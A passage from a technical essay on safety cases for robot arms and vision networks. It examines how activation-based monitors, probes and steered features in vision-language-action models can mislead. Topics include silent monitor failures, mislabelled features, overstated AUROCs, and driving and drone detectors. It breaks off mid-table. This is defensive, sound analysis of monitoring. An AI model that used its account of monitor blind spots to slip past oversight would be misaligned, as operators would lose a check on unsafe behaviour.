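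The same percentages may not hold for VLAs, but the result is a good reason to treat every retraining as a change to the indicator. UL 4600 already requires developers to consider their indicators when they assess a software update. In the canteen, a different alarm rate after an update could mean the arm has changed, the probe no longer fits, or both. The developer would need to rerun a fixed set of tests before comparing new alarm rates with old ones.

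### When the monitor stays silent

A rise in alarms prompts the operator to investigate. But if wet glasses slip without any sign in the activations, or an update makes the probe insensitive, the alarm rate stays low and the operator has no reason to look. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its indicator remains within the threshold.

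Herd and Heinemann's rule makes this worse, because it treats the absence of violations as support for the claim. After 100 more days below the threshold, belief in the canteen example would rise from 0.925 to 0.979, and uncertainty would fall from 0.05 to 0.014. These values would be the same if the monitor had stopped working on the first of those days. The rule was reasonable in their experiment because the simulator registered every missed cone, but the absence of violations on an internal monitor is much weaker evidence.

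The usual reply is that operators should compare alarms with what happened. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with lagging results and recalibrating the indicators. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check other indicators, including one that registers any loss that occurred without a warning from the indicators lower in the safety case. In the canteen, such a loss could be a glass that broke near someone's hand while the alarm rate was normal.

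Such events are too rare to be the only check, so someone should also review recordings of ordinary tasks, including a random sample of those without an alarm. Reviewing only tasks with alarms can reveal false alarms but not missed failures. With the canteen monitor's usual detection rate and 5% of tasks failing, a sample of 300 tasks without an alarm should contain three or four failures. If the monitor had stopped raising alarms, the sample should contain about 15. A reviewer could therefore detect a broken monitor by watching a few hours of video, even if 100 days of low alarm rates had not revealed the fault.

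The audits could also change how the update works. Herd and Heinemann suggest treating leading and lagging indicators as separate claims. Violations of leading indicators would reduce confidence at once, while periodic results from lagging indicators would add to the evidence for or against the claim. They also suggest letting uncertainty grow when no fresh evidence arrives, but leave the details of combining the two kinds of indicator to future work. A developer could go further and let only audited successes raise confidence.

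Audits work best for failures that are fairly common. If one task in 100,000 injured someone, a sample of 300 tasks would almost certainly contain no injury, whether or not the monitor worked. Reviewers also have to look for harm as well as failed tasks, since a robot can hurt someone and still complete its task.

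## Do the features mean what the safety argument says?

Suppose the canteen's developer finds a feature, names it "glass held securely", and writes a safety case in which the arm stops whenever the feature is inactive. The argument depends on the name being accurate. But the developer chose the name after watching some recordings, and the feature may track something else that coincided with a good grip in those recordings, such as the arm being above the left-hand rack.

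Such a name can stand for three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means for "glass held securely" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can tell good grips from bad ones. | Accuracy on new recordings, compared with simple baselines |
| Used | The policy's movements depend on the feature. | Changing the feature changes the movement as predicted |
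| Stable | The feature still tracks the grip in new conditions. | Accuracy with new glasses, racks, lighting and software |

### What probe accuracy shows

High accuracy is the usual evidence that something is decodable, but a probe can fit many labels by chance because an activation contains thousands of numbers. Ahmed and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on untrained networks. They could not name any feature in the dictionary of an untrained OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, and a probe on the action expert of an untrained π0.5 did no better than guessing. Yang and Mokalla found in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the confidence of a probe for movement direction was the best sign that π0.5 would fail. A control with random labels indicated that this result depended on giving the probe meaningful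 labels.

Another check is to train the same probe on a network that doesn't control the robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their progress probe on π0.5 and also on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that forms π0.5's backbone, before any robot training. In simulation, the π0.5 probe explained 83% of the variation in progress on successful attempts, and the PaliGemma probe explained 69%. Their AUROCs for detecting failures were 0.93 and 0.88, respectively. Training on robot actions seems to add something, but much of the signal is present without it. That part probably comes from what the camera shows rather than from how the policy chooses its actions.

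Results for one vision-language-action model may not apply to another. According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, linear probes recover movement-related features accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA.

### The instruction says one sauce, the arm takes another

Information can be easy to decode and still have little influence on what the robot does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed several objects within a robot's reach and changed only the name of the object in the instruction, for example from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. In simulation, two VLAs and two world-action models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts, and for the newly named object in at most 13%. On a real arm, π0.5 went for the original object in 81% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 94%.

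Yet linear probes on both VLAs identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The probes used the vectors of the words in the instruction, so their accuracy shows little more than that the network hadn't discarded the text. A probe that output "BBQ sauce" correctly identified the object named in the instruction but usually failed to predict what the arm would pick up.

A safety case has to specify which of these it means. A monitor could still use the reading to compare the named object with the one the gripper approaches, even though the policy largely ignores the name. But ordinary software could take the name from the instruction without using activations.

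Whether a policy uses some piece of information can also depend on the task. Grant, Zhao and Wang studied more than 25,000 rollouts with three models for an early version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They reported that an empty instruction didn't reduce success, and concluded that the models take in language without using it. The current version covers more than 420,000 rollouts with five VLAs and one model that takes no instructions, and draws a narrower conclusion. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success fell from 91% to 32% on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly clear, and from 93% to 6% where the same scene allowed several goals. Probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in all five VLAs, yet π0.5 did a task it was told not to do in 29 of 30 attempts.

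The change between the versions is a good reason to limit any claim about use to the tasks in the experiment. For example, a canteen arm might ignore "carefully" when unloading one kind of rack but respond to the word when unloading another.

### Changing a feature to see what the robot does

To test whether a policy uses a feature, researchers change the feature while the robot works. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this with neurons. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is. They found the words that each vector makes most likely, and hand-picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose words were about moving fast or slowly. They then held each group's activity at a constant level.

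They first tried this with OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, with ten attempts per task and setting. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group. This comparison doesn't show whether both groups worked or only one.

Tests on a real robot arm suggest that only some groups of neurons have the effect their labels imply. Häon and colleagues trained π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model, on recordings in which an arm carried a toy at various heights or speeds, without mentioning these differences in the instructions. Over ten attempts each, changing the "low" group of neurons gave the lowest paths and changing the "slow" group gave the smallest movements, while changing the "high" and "fast" groups had little effect. Changing random groups of neurons also made little difference, so the choice of neurons mattered for "low" and "slow". In the speed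 test, however, the arm carried out only the unchanged movements, and the researchers compared these with the movements the network would have produced with the neurons changed.

A single name could also cover different behaviours. Häon and colleagues warn that one group can combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". In a monitor, the first might be reassuring and the second a reason for an alarm, so the name "slow" isn't precise enough for a safety argument.

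In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found a feature in π0.5 that became active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. When they strengthened it in three simulated tasks, the robot approached the object and hovered without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying objects made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where it once pushed a basket out of the way. Both results fit the features' apparent meanings. But many other features with equally clear activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects, so a clear pattern in recordings is not enough to show that the policy uses a feature.

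Successfully steering a robot by forcing a feature to an unusual strength shows that the feature can influence the robot, but not that the robot normally relies on it. Removing the feature tests this more directly, but a network may represent the same thing in several places. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. A monitor that tracks only one of several redundant features could therefore miss a change in the others.

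### Names that work in only one kitchen

A feature can be decodable and used, yet still be of little value after the robot moves to a different room. To study this, Swann and colleagues checked when each dictionary feature was active across hundreds of recordings. They classed a feature as general if it responded to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many recordings, and as memorised if it stayed active throughout one recording or a few recordings of the same scene.

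The researchers trained a small classifier on 30 features they had labelled by hand. It used four measurements of each feature: the share of recordings in which it was active, how often it switched on, how strong it became and how long it stayed on. They applied the classifier to models trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robots in many places.

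| Model and training data | Active features | General | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

In a separate sample of 120 features, people could interpret 95. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning that applies to only one scene. If "glass held securely" were such a feature, it might stay inactive in a new kitchen even when the grip was firm, and the arm would keep stopping. A memorised feature for "glass slipping" would be worse, because it would stay inactive while glasses fell.

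The exact percentages deserve some caution, because thirty examples are few and Swann and colleagues left out ambiguous features. They acknowledge that the classifier can label a feature as memorised just because the event it tracks is rare, and this could well happen to features that track dangerous events. They recommend comparing the models with one another instead of relying on the exact percentages. The more varied DROID data was associated with about four times as many general features. Before building a monitor on a feature, a developer could apply the same measurements and reject the feature if it is active in only a few scenes.

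A feature's name can also be wrong because two things, such as an object and its position, always occurred together. Grant and colleagues recorded activations from π0.5 while a real arm put a soft toy in a bowl, then inserted them while the arm was under an instruction to stack blocks. The arm went for the toy in 18 of 26 attempts. When they inserted block-stacking activations under the toy instruction, it stacked the blocks in all 26. Random changes to the activations of the same size produced the recorded task in only 1 of 48 attempts. The researchers then moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the inserted activations, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 attempts and closed its gripper there, even if the spot was empty. Without them, it went to the object's new position.

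Grant and colleagues see this as evidence that VLAs store movements tied to fixed positions. The experiment is less conclusive than it sounds, because they replaced activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which comes close to replaying the recorded movements. It does show that activations this late in the network represent a place to reach for, not the object itself. A developer might name a feature there "reaching for the toy", and every recording would support the name as long as the toy stayed in one place. The developer could easily test the name by moving the toy.

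### Methods made for language models

Many methods for finding and naming features come from research on language models. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists seven properties of language models that these methods rely on, and sorts VLAs into seven types of design. Each type lacks between two and six of the properties. The methods still produce plausible numbers for VLAs, but the numbers no longer mean what they do for language models. In the table below, the left column lists five of the properties and the right column describes π0.5.

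| Property of a typical language model | π0.5 |
|---|---|
| One stream of activations runs through the whole network. | The backbone and the action expert each have their own. |
| One matrix converts activations into words. | The action expert produces continuous movements, not words. |
| All layers have the same form. | Activations have 2,048 numbers per token in the backbone and 1,024 in the action expert. |
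| One pass through the network produces each output. | The action expert refines a movement over several steps. |
| Each output has one correct answer to check against. | Many different movements can complete the task. |

Häon and colleagues' method names features using the matrix that converts activations into words. They could apply it to both VLAs they steered because those models produce movements as tokens, but it couldn't name features in π0.5's action expert, which has no such matrix.

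Measures of a dictionary's quality can mislead in the same way. Grant and colleagues built dictionaries from π0.5's action expert after averaging the 50 tokens that represent a chunk of actions. The dictionaries reproduced the averages with an error of at most 5%, which is normally considered good. But when the robot ran on the reproduced activations, its success rate fell from 90% to 3%, because averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The runway dictionary's figure of over 90% is the same kind of measure, so it can't show that the dictionary kept the information that determines the corners.

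A monitor that only reads activations doesn't disturb the robot like this, and an average may be enough to detect a failure. But a developer who wants to argue that a dictionary contains everything relevant to the robot's movements should run the robot on the reproduced activations, as Grant and colleagues did.

### A probe with an AUROC of 0.972

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tried to predict failures caused by bad camera images. They ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five simulated tasks, and it succeeded in 57 of the 100 attempts. When they added a black rectangle to the images, it succeeded in 17.

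For each failed attempt, software recorded the failure time as the first moment when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped the right one or stopped making progress, or as the end of the attempt if none of these happened. Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe to recognise the last 20 steps before the failure time, and tested whether it gave higher scores to the last 15 steps than to earlier ones. They tried three of the network's 32 layers. Within failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe on layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.972. A method that measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image moved slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

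A developer might be tempted to name the probe's direction "about to fail", but several other explanations fit the result.

The probe may have recognised moments from its training data, which could be enough for it to score well. Mahato and Ren used separate runs for training and testing, but with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The changes to the images were also the same, because they depended only on the seed, task, attempt number and time step. A test attempt could therefore be almost a copy of a training attempt.

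The probe may also have tracked only elapsed time. If an attempt runs for 500 steps and fails only because time runs out, the steps that the probe should recognise are the last ones. A clock would rank all of them above every earlier step, giving an AUROC of 1.0 without any information about the robot. Mahato and Ren didn't compare their probe with a clock. Ahmed and colleagues compared their own monitor with a time-based rule that raises an alarm when an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones. The rule reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure onset, while their features reacted 10 to 28 steps after it, so the features must contain information beyond elapsed time.

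The probe may instead have responded to something visible, such as an arm that has stopped moving or an object in the wrong place. A separate camera-based detector might then work just as well. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that outperforming the action-variation method doesn't show that activations add anything beyond the image.

They did test whether the probe was just responding to the rectangle. They applied it, without retraining, to failed attempts in which the whole image was shifted, and its AUROC was 0.689. The rectangle is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the probe could still be responding to poor image quality in general or to progress through the task. They also tried changing the colours, but the robot didn't fail in any of those 100 attempts, so there were no failures to detect.

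With unaltered images, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt, which would be far too many for an operator. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA often fails with unaltered images too, so this isn't quite a false-alarm rate. The number also depends on the threshold, which Mahato and Ren set so that 5% of the steps in these same attempts would exceed it. Any other score with a threshold set this way would have exceeded it equally often. Each warning lasted three steps and warnings took up 2.63% of the time, so the average attempt must have lasted about 380 steps, of which about 19 were above the threshold. A higher threshold would give fewer warnings but miss more failures, and choosing one requires separate data.

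When the robot paused during each warning, the probe became less accurate, and its AUROC with the rectangle fell from 0.972 to 0.815. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the underlying difficulty. A VLA's activations influence the robot's actions, which change the scene and therefore the next activations. A monitor that intervenes becomes part of this loop, so the situations it judges may differ from those in its training data. A developer therefore has to measure the monitor's accuracy with its interventions switched on.

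Mahato and Ren describe most of these weaknesses themselves and claim only that the information can be decoded under the conditions they tested. A stronger test would use new starting positions and seeds, failure times that a person has checked, and comparisons with a clock and an image-only detector.

### Are known error rates enough?

A developer could reply that if an alarm sounds in time for 95% of dangerous slips and rarely at other times, the worker is equally safe whatever the feature represents.

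The reply is right that the policy doesn't have to use the feature, since a feature the policy ignores can still precede a failure. But the reply doesn't help an argument like the one in the runway study, which fails if the output doesn't depend on the content features.

But an error rate is only known for conditions like those in the test. The AUROC of 0.972 was also a measured result, and it fell to 0.689 with a different fault in the image. Knowing what a score measures helps an engineer predict where its performance will drop. On a real robot arm, the progress probe by Bhardwaj and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks absent from its training data. On pouring coffee beans without spilling, however, its AUROC was 0.26 after training on all six tasks and 0.84 when pouring was among the unseen ones. With 20 attempts per task, neither number is reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues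 suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. A simpler possible reason is that a robot can spill beans while pouring on schedule. An engineer who knows that the score measures delay can anticipate this and add a sensor for spills, but one who doesn't know what the score measures would have to discover the weakness in a test first.

How much the features' meaning matters depends on the monitor's role. If the monitor is a supporting measure, its features don't need to mean what the safety argument says, because the worker's safety doesn't depend on the monitor and measured error rates are enough to claim a modest benefit.

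A monitor used to keep the safety argument up to date doesn't need a named feature. Its score must keep tracking the same thing, though, or alarm rates from different periods can't be compared. If the operator uses a feature called "wet glass" to conclude that all the glasses are dry, the name must also be accurate.

Error rates alone could be enough for a safety function if the required rate is modest and the conditions are narrow, such as one type of glass in one kitchen. If the target is too strict to confirm by testing, the developer needs another reason to expect the alarm to keep working, and a stable feature with a well-tested meaning could be part of that reason. Of the features described here, those of Ahmed and colleagues come closest to this standard. They tested the features' names on new episodes and used the features to detect failures on a real arm. However, they have changed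 a feature to steer the robot only in simulation, and they have yet to test the arm with more varied object positions.

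## How reliable are detectors built on vision and video features?

Many internal monitors for vision networks compare the current activations with those the network produced on its training data, and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. They do this without identifying specific features. Researchers have tested such monitors since at least 2018, so there is a longer record of error rates for vision networks than for VLAs.

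### Three ways to recognise unfamiliar activations

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron in a layer was on (above zero) or off. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training images again.
2. For each class, such as "stop sign", store the on/off patterns of the images that the network classified correctly.
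3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in no more than a chosen number of neurons.
4. During operation, raise an alarm if the new pattern isn't among those stored for the class that the network has chosen.

If the stored pattern for three neurons is 001, allowing one neuron to differ adds 101, 011 and 000. Allowing such differences is necessary because even 40 neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, and the training images produce only a tiny fraction of them.

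Cheng and colleagues tested this on a network that misclassified 1.19% of handwritten digits. The table converts their percentages into counts for 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 119.

| Differences allowed | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Allowing more differences makes each alarm more likely to signal an error, but the monitor then misses most errors. Cheng and colleagues point out that an alarm always means the pattern is new, so they expect the monitor to be easier to certify than a statistical detector. However, a new pattern does not mean that the network's answer is wrong. With no differences allowed, the network had classified 684 of the 766 flagged images correctly.

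On/off patterns also discard how active each neuron is. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) therefore stored each neuron's lowest and highest values for each class. In their worked example, images of one class give two neurons the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). These values define a box that runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new image with values (0.10, 0.30) to this class, the monitor raises an alarm because 0.10 is outside the first neuron's range.

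Checking a box takes very little computation, since the computer only compares each number with two limits. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, or use several small boxes per class if the normal values form separate groups. But the method needs many examples. For traffic signs, Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which wasn't enough, so they had to use coarser boxes and enlarge them by 10%. This could be a problem for rare but dangerous situations, because examples of them are the hardest to collect.

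Boxes also ignore how neurons vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, which researchers adapted to network activations in 2018, takes this into account:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the new activation, μ is the average training activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how strongly it varies with the others. For two numbers, the formula becomes

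d = √((s² − 2rst + t²) / (1 − r²))

where s and t are how many standard deviations each number is above its average, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose r is 0.8, so the two numbers usually rise and fall together. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, the distance is √(1.6/0.36), or 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is √(14.4/0.36), or 6.3. A box that extends 2 standard deviations in each direction would accept both activations, whereas a distance threshold of 3 would flag the second.

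The distance works best if the normal activations form a single cloud around their average. If they form two separate groups, the empty space between the groups may count as normal. A common alternative measures the distance to the nearest stored training activations. This requires no assumption about the cloud's shape, but it needs more memory and computation.

### An unusual image and a wrong answer

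All three methods detect unfamiliar inputs, but a safety case usually needs evidence of whether the network's output is wrong. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that classifies small photographs. The network still recognised a cat after they brightened the photograph until it looked badly overexposed, so an alarm would have rejected a correct answer. The same network misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog, which a detector of unusual images would not be expected to flag.

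It is also unclear how different an image must be to count as unusual. The network classified 94% of the original photographs correctly, 80% at a brightness factor of 2 and 38% at a factor of 4. A monitor's published accuracy depends on which of these images its evaluators choose to count as unusual.

The choice of test can change which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and test images, and the monitors ranked differently for detecting unusual images than for detecting errors. In a separate test, a simple box monitor caught 75% of errors on average. Building the boxes without misclassified training images raised this to 77%, and about two-thirds of the alarms then corresponded to actual errors.

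Dario and colleagues' runway monitor works in much the same way, but it caught only 20% of the network's errors and rejected 8% of its correct results. Differences between the tests may explain part of this gap. In a third of Guérin and colleagues' combinations, the unusual images showed kinds of object the network had no label for. Every answer to such an image is wrong, so any alarm about it counts as a success. The runway test had no such images, so it is closer to the normal use of a landing system, which usually films runways.

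### Detection rates on the road

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared many detectors of unusual street scenes. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of normal images, so it raised false alarms on the other 5%. The table shows the share of unusual images that three of the detectors caught at that threshold. Raising alarms at random at the same rate would catch 5%.

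| Unusual images | Nearest training activations | Gradients of the driving network | Separate vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | 22% | 57% | 84% |
| Objects added by image editing | 9% | 6% | 98% |
| Dense artificial fog | 12% | 94% | 100% |
| Artificial rain | 6% | 100% | 98% |

The first two detectors use the network that labels the street scene. The nearest-activation method hardly beats random alarms in rain. The gradient method, which measures how strongly the network's parameters would need to change in response to an image, works very well for fog and rain but fails on added objects. Testing it only in bad weather would therefore greatly overstate its reliability.

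The third detector takes its features from Grounding DINO, a large vision model with much broader training, and learns how common each combination of features is in normal street scenes. Because it doesn't use the activations of the network it protects, it isn't an internal monitor, and a flaw in that network can't affect it.

Keser and colleagues highlighted the best of many combinations of vision model and statistical method after testing them on these images, so a new test would probably give somewhat lower figures. The hazard images also come from a different collection than the normal ones, so the detector may partly respond to other differences between the two collections. Its detection rate fell to about 65% in real rain without drops on the lens.

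Keser and colleagues also checked whether unusual images led to errors. They applied a driving network trained on one set of street scenes to images from India, and kept only the quarter that the monitor scored as most familiar. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 44% to 49%. The network therefore did better on familiar images, but the car would have had to discard three-quarters of its images to get this improvement.

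### Road users that the network misses

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested an internal monitor directly on a dangerous kind of error. A network used laser-scanner data to locate vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The researchers counted a frame as an error if, within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, the network missed any of these road users or placed one more than 3 metres from its true position. This happened in 15% of the 6,019 test frames.

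Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor summarises each channel of activations with five numbers: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then processes the summaries of four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds. It had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same design with one frame and 0.617 for a method based on the nearest training activations. The object detector's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one often gets a high confidence score.

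| Errors caught | Correct frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

In 1,000 frames, the monitor at the 80% setting would catch about 122 of the 153 errors and raise about 425 false alarms. At two frames per second, that is almost one false alarm every second. A car couldn't brake for each one. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor only as a supplement to other evidence.

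The detector may also be of little use for keeping a safety argument up to date. If it were set to catch 50% of frames with errors, and the share of such frames doubled from 15% to 30%, the alarm rate would rise only from about 28% to 32%. A small increase in false alarms could produce the same rise.

The choice of layer mattered more than the number of layers. Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues had both monitored layers close to the output, assuming that these contain the most meaningful information. In *TRIM*, the layer group closest to the output performed worst of the three when used alone, with an AUROC of 0.637, and adding it to the other two lowered their performance. Early layers preserve more spatial detail, which probably helps with objects that reflect only a few laser points. A developer therefore can't assume that the best layer in one kind of network suits another.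 Yatbaz and colleagues compared the layers on the same scenes they used for their final results, so the figure of 0.704 may be slightly too high.

The monitor could also predict errors to some extent. A version with all three layer groups had an AUROC of 0.692 for errors in the current frame and 0.687 for errors 1.5 seconds later. The same pedestrian may remain undetected for several seconds, so the monitor could be recognising an error that has already started. The 1.5-second result therefore doesn't establish that the monitor can warn of an error before it begins.

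### Do the activations add anything?

An internal monitor is harder to justify if a simpler check of the network's output works just as well. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani and Hogale, 2026) compares the two approaches on LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around a car, and VAD, which plans the car's path.

| Network and error | AUROC with activations | AUROC without activations |
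|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes far from their true position | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| VAD: planned path far from the correct one | 0.868 | 0.924 |

For LaneSegNet, the monitor without activations used only the finished map. For VAD, it used the planned path, the driving command and the car's state, such as its motion. Adding activations to either monitor gave no statistically clear improvement. Advani and Hogale found the same for many other definitions of a planning failure.

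The internal monitor reached an AUROC of 0.868, but the test didn't detect an improvement over a monitor without activations. This weakens the claim that activations supply evidence that input and output checks cannot. Activations may still contain extra information, because a different probe might extract it or the improvement might be too small for the test to detect. A developer who wants credit for an internal monitor should show how many errors it catches that a monitor without activations misses.

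### What simple checks leave over in flight

In the runway experiment, the simple image check caught every error on badly overexposed images, as on noisy ones, so the box monitor added nothing. With a medium amount of frosted blur, however, the network was wrong on 39% of images. The image check and the box monitor each caught 16% of those errors, and together they caught 29%, so most errors were still missed. The two must have caught largely different errors, which gives Dario and colleagues some reason to call them complementary.

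*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) tested simple checks on a real drone standing in for an air taxi, which must not land if anyone is on the landing site. A neural network searched the camera images for people, represented by mannequins. The drone's operational design domain allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera pointing almost straight down.

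The network found 51% of the mannequins across all flights and 87% in images taken within these limits. The share of its detections that were correct rose from 74% to 96%. The researchers deliberately included flights at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so the size of the improvement depends partly on how many such flights they made. Still, the drone can measure its height and speed with ordinary sensors, and engineers can verify a check on those measurements much more easily than a probe.

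In the last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of clear adhesive tape on the camera to blur the images. A measure of how many edges an image contains was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 in the comparison flights. This measure alone therefore completely separated the blurred images from the comparison images, at least for blur this strong.

But the network missed 13% of the mannequins even within the permitted limits. An internal monitor would have to catch these errors to be worth adding, and Torens and colleagues didn't test such a monitor.

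### A monitor that learns from damaged images

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor to recognise conditions in which a network becomes unreliable. They started with a network that identified speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five levels of blur to 4,110 images, which gave 25 sets, and measured the network's accuracy on each set.

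| Network's accuracy on the set | Response of the car | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

A second network, trained to choose the right response from a single image, did so for 92% of the test images. Like the separate vision model in the driving benchmark, it uses the camera image rather than the first network's activations.

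The result is less impressive than it first appears. A monitor that always chose "drive normally" would be right for 60% of the images, because 15 of the 25 sets have that label. Vardal and colleagues also split the images at random, so a sign in the test data could appear in the training data with a different amount of haze, and every combination of haze and blur in the test data was also in the training data.

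More importantly, the labels describe whole sets of images. If the network gets 75% of a set right, the monitor's correct choice is "drive normally" for all of it, including the quarter the network gets wrong. The 92% therefore measures how well the monitor recognises bad conditions, not the share of the network's wrong answers it catches.

This suits the purpose Vardal and colleagues describe, which is to detect changes that invalidate the safety case. They acknowledge that real conditions are more complex than even layered haze and blur. A useful next test would use photographs taken in real fog, with signs that don't appear in the training data.

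### Predicting what comes next

A world model can work as a monitor without examples of errors. It learns from normal operation how a scene or robot changes, predicts the next state and compares the prediction with what happens. A large difference triggers an alarm.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) calculates two Mahalanobis distances from a robot's movements. The first compares the model's current internal estimate of the robot's dynamics with estimates from normal runs. It should increase after changes the model was built to represent, which might include a heavier load. The second compares the model's prediction errors with those from normal runs and should increase after other changes.

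AWARE also adjusts the prediction error for the model's uncertainty. If a prediction is wrong by 6 millimetres and the expected error was about 2, the adjusted error is 3. If the expected error was about 6, the adjusted error is 1. This should reduce false alarms when the robot's movements are hard to predict, but it also makes the monitor less sensitive when the model is most uncertain.

There is little evidence for monitors that predict video. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) concerns a robot that films gauges to take measurements. Its model is trained to compress each frame and predict the compressed version of the next one. The test data consist of 45 successful videos, 37 failed ones and 53 in which shadows, glare or blur prevented a measurement. With so few videos, a developer whose monitor caught all 37 failures could claim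 with 95% confidence only that it catches at least about 92% of such failures. A monitor that raised no false alarms in the 45 successful videos could still have a false-alarm rate of 6%.

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) uses a world model for autonomous racing, with 25 normal driving sequences from a real track. Its tests include dark images, blurred images and delays. A late image can look normal, so delays are a good reason to use more than single frames. A monitor that uses several frames and the steering commands could detect that the view isn't changing as it should. The world model is separate from the network that predicts whether the car will remain safe, so the world model's internal state can't show how that network has misinterpreted its input.

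Like distance from the training data, prediction error does not directly measure whether the robot is working correctly. If someone unexpectedly walks through the background, the error may be large although the robot is working correctly. If a perception network keeps missing a parked car, the video may still be easy to predict, so the monitor may not raise an alarm.

*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) reports clearer figures, although it uses vehicle data recorded over time instead of video. Its network learns by predicting an internal summary of missing data from the data it has. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor detected 23.4% of anomalies, compared with 14.8% for a simpler baseline. At a rate of 5%, it detected 52.9%, compared with 28.5% for the baseline.

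If one recording in 100 contained an anomaly, about one alarm in five would be genuine at the 1% setting. Engineers looking for unusual recordings to add to their tests could accept that rate, since they would discard only about four recordings for each useful one. A car that braked at every alarm would brake needlessly about four times for each anomaly it detected, and would miss three-quarters of the anomalies.

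## How many robot failures are caught in time?

A developer can let a robot attempt a task hundreds of times, especially in simulation, and record which attempts went wrong. Developers can therefore train monitors for VLAs on failures, whereas many monitors for vision networks are trained only on normal data. However, someone has to decide when each failure began. A robot that follows verbal instructions will also get tasks that were not in the monitor's training data.

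### One label per rollout

The detector in *SAFE* needs only one label for each rollout, success or failure. During training, every moment of a failed rollout counts as a failure, including the moments before anything went wrong. The summing version of the detector scores each moment between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. If the first four moments score 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the total rises from 0.1 to 1.7. The recurrent version outputs one score between 0 and 1.

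The researchers trained the detector on some simulated tasks and tested it on others. The table gives AUROCs for the summing version and for a comparison method that measures how close the activations are to those of earlier failures and successes.

| VLA and simulator | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Distance method, unseen tasks |
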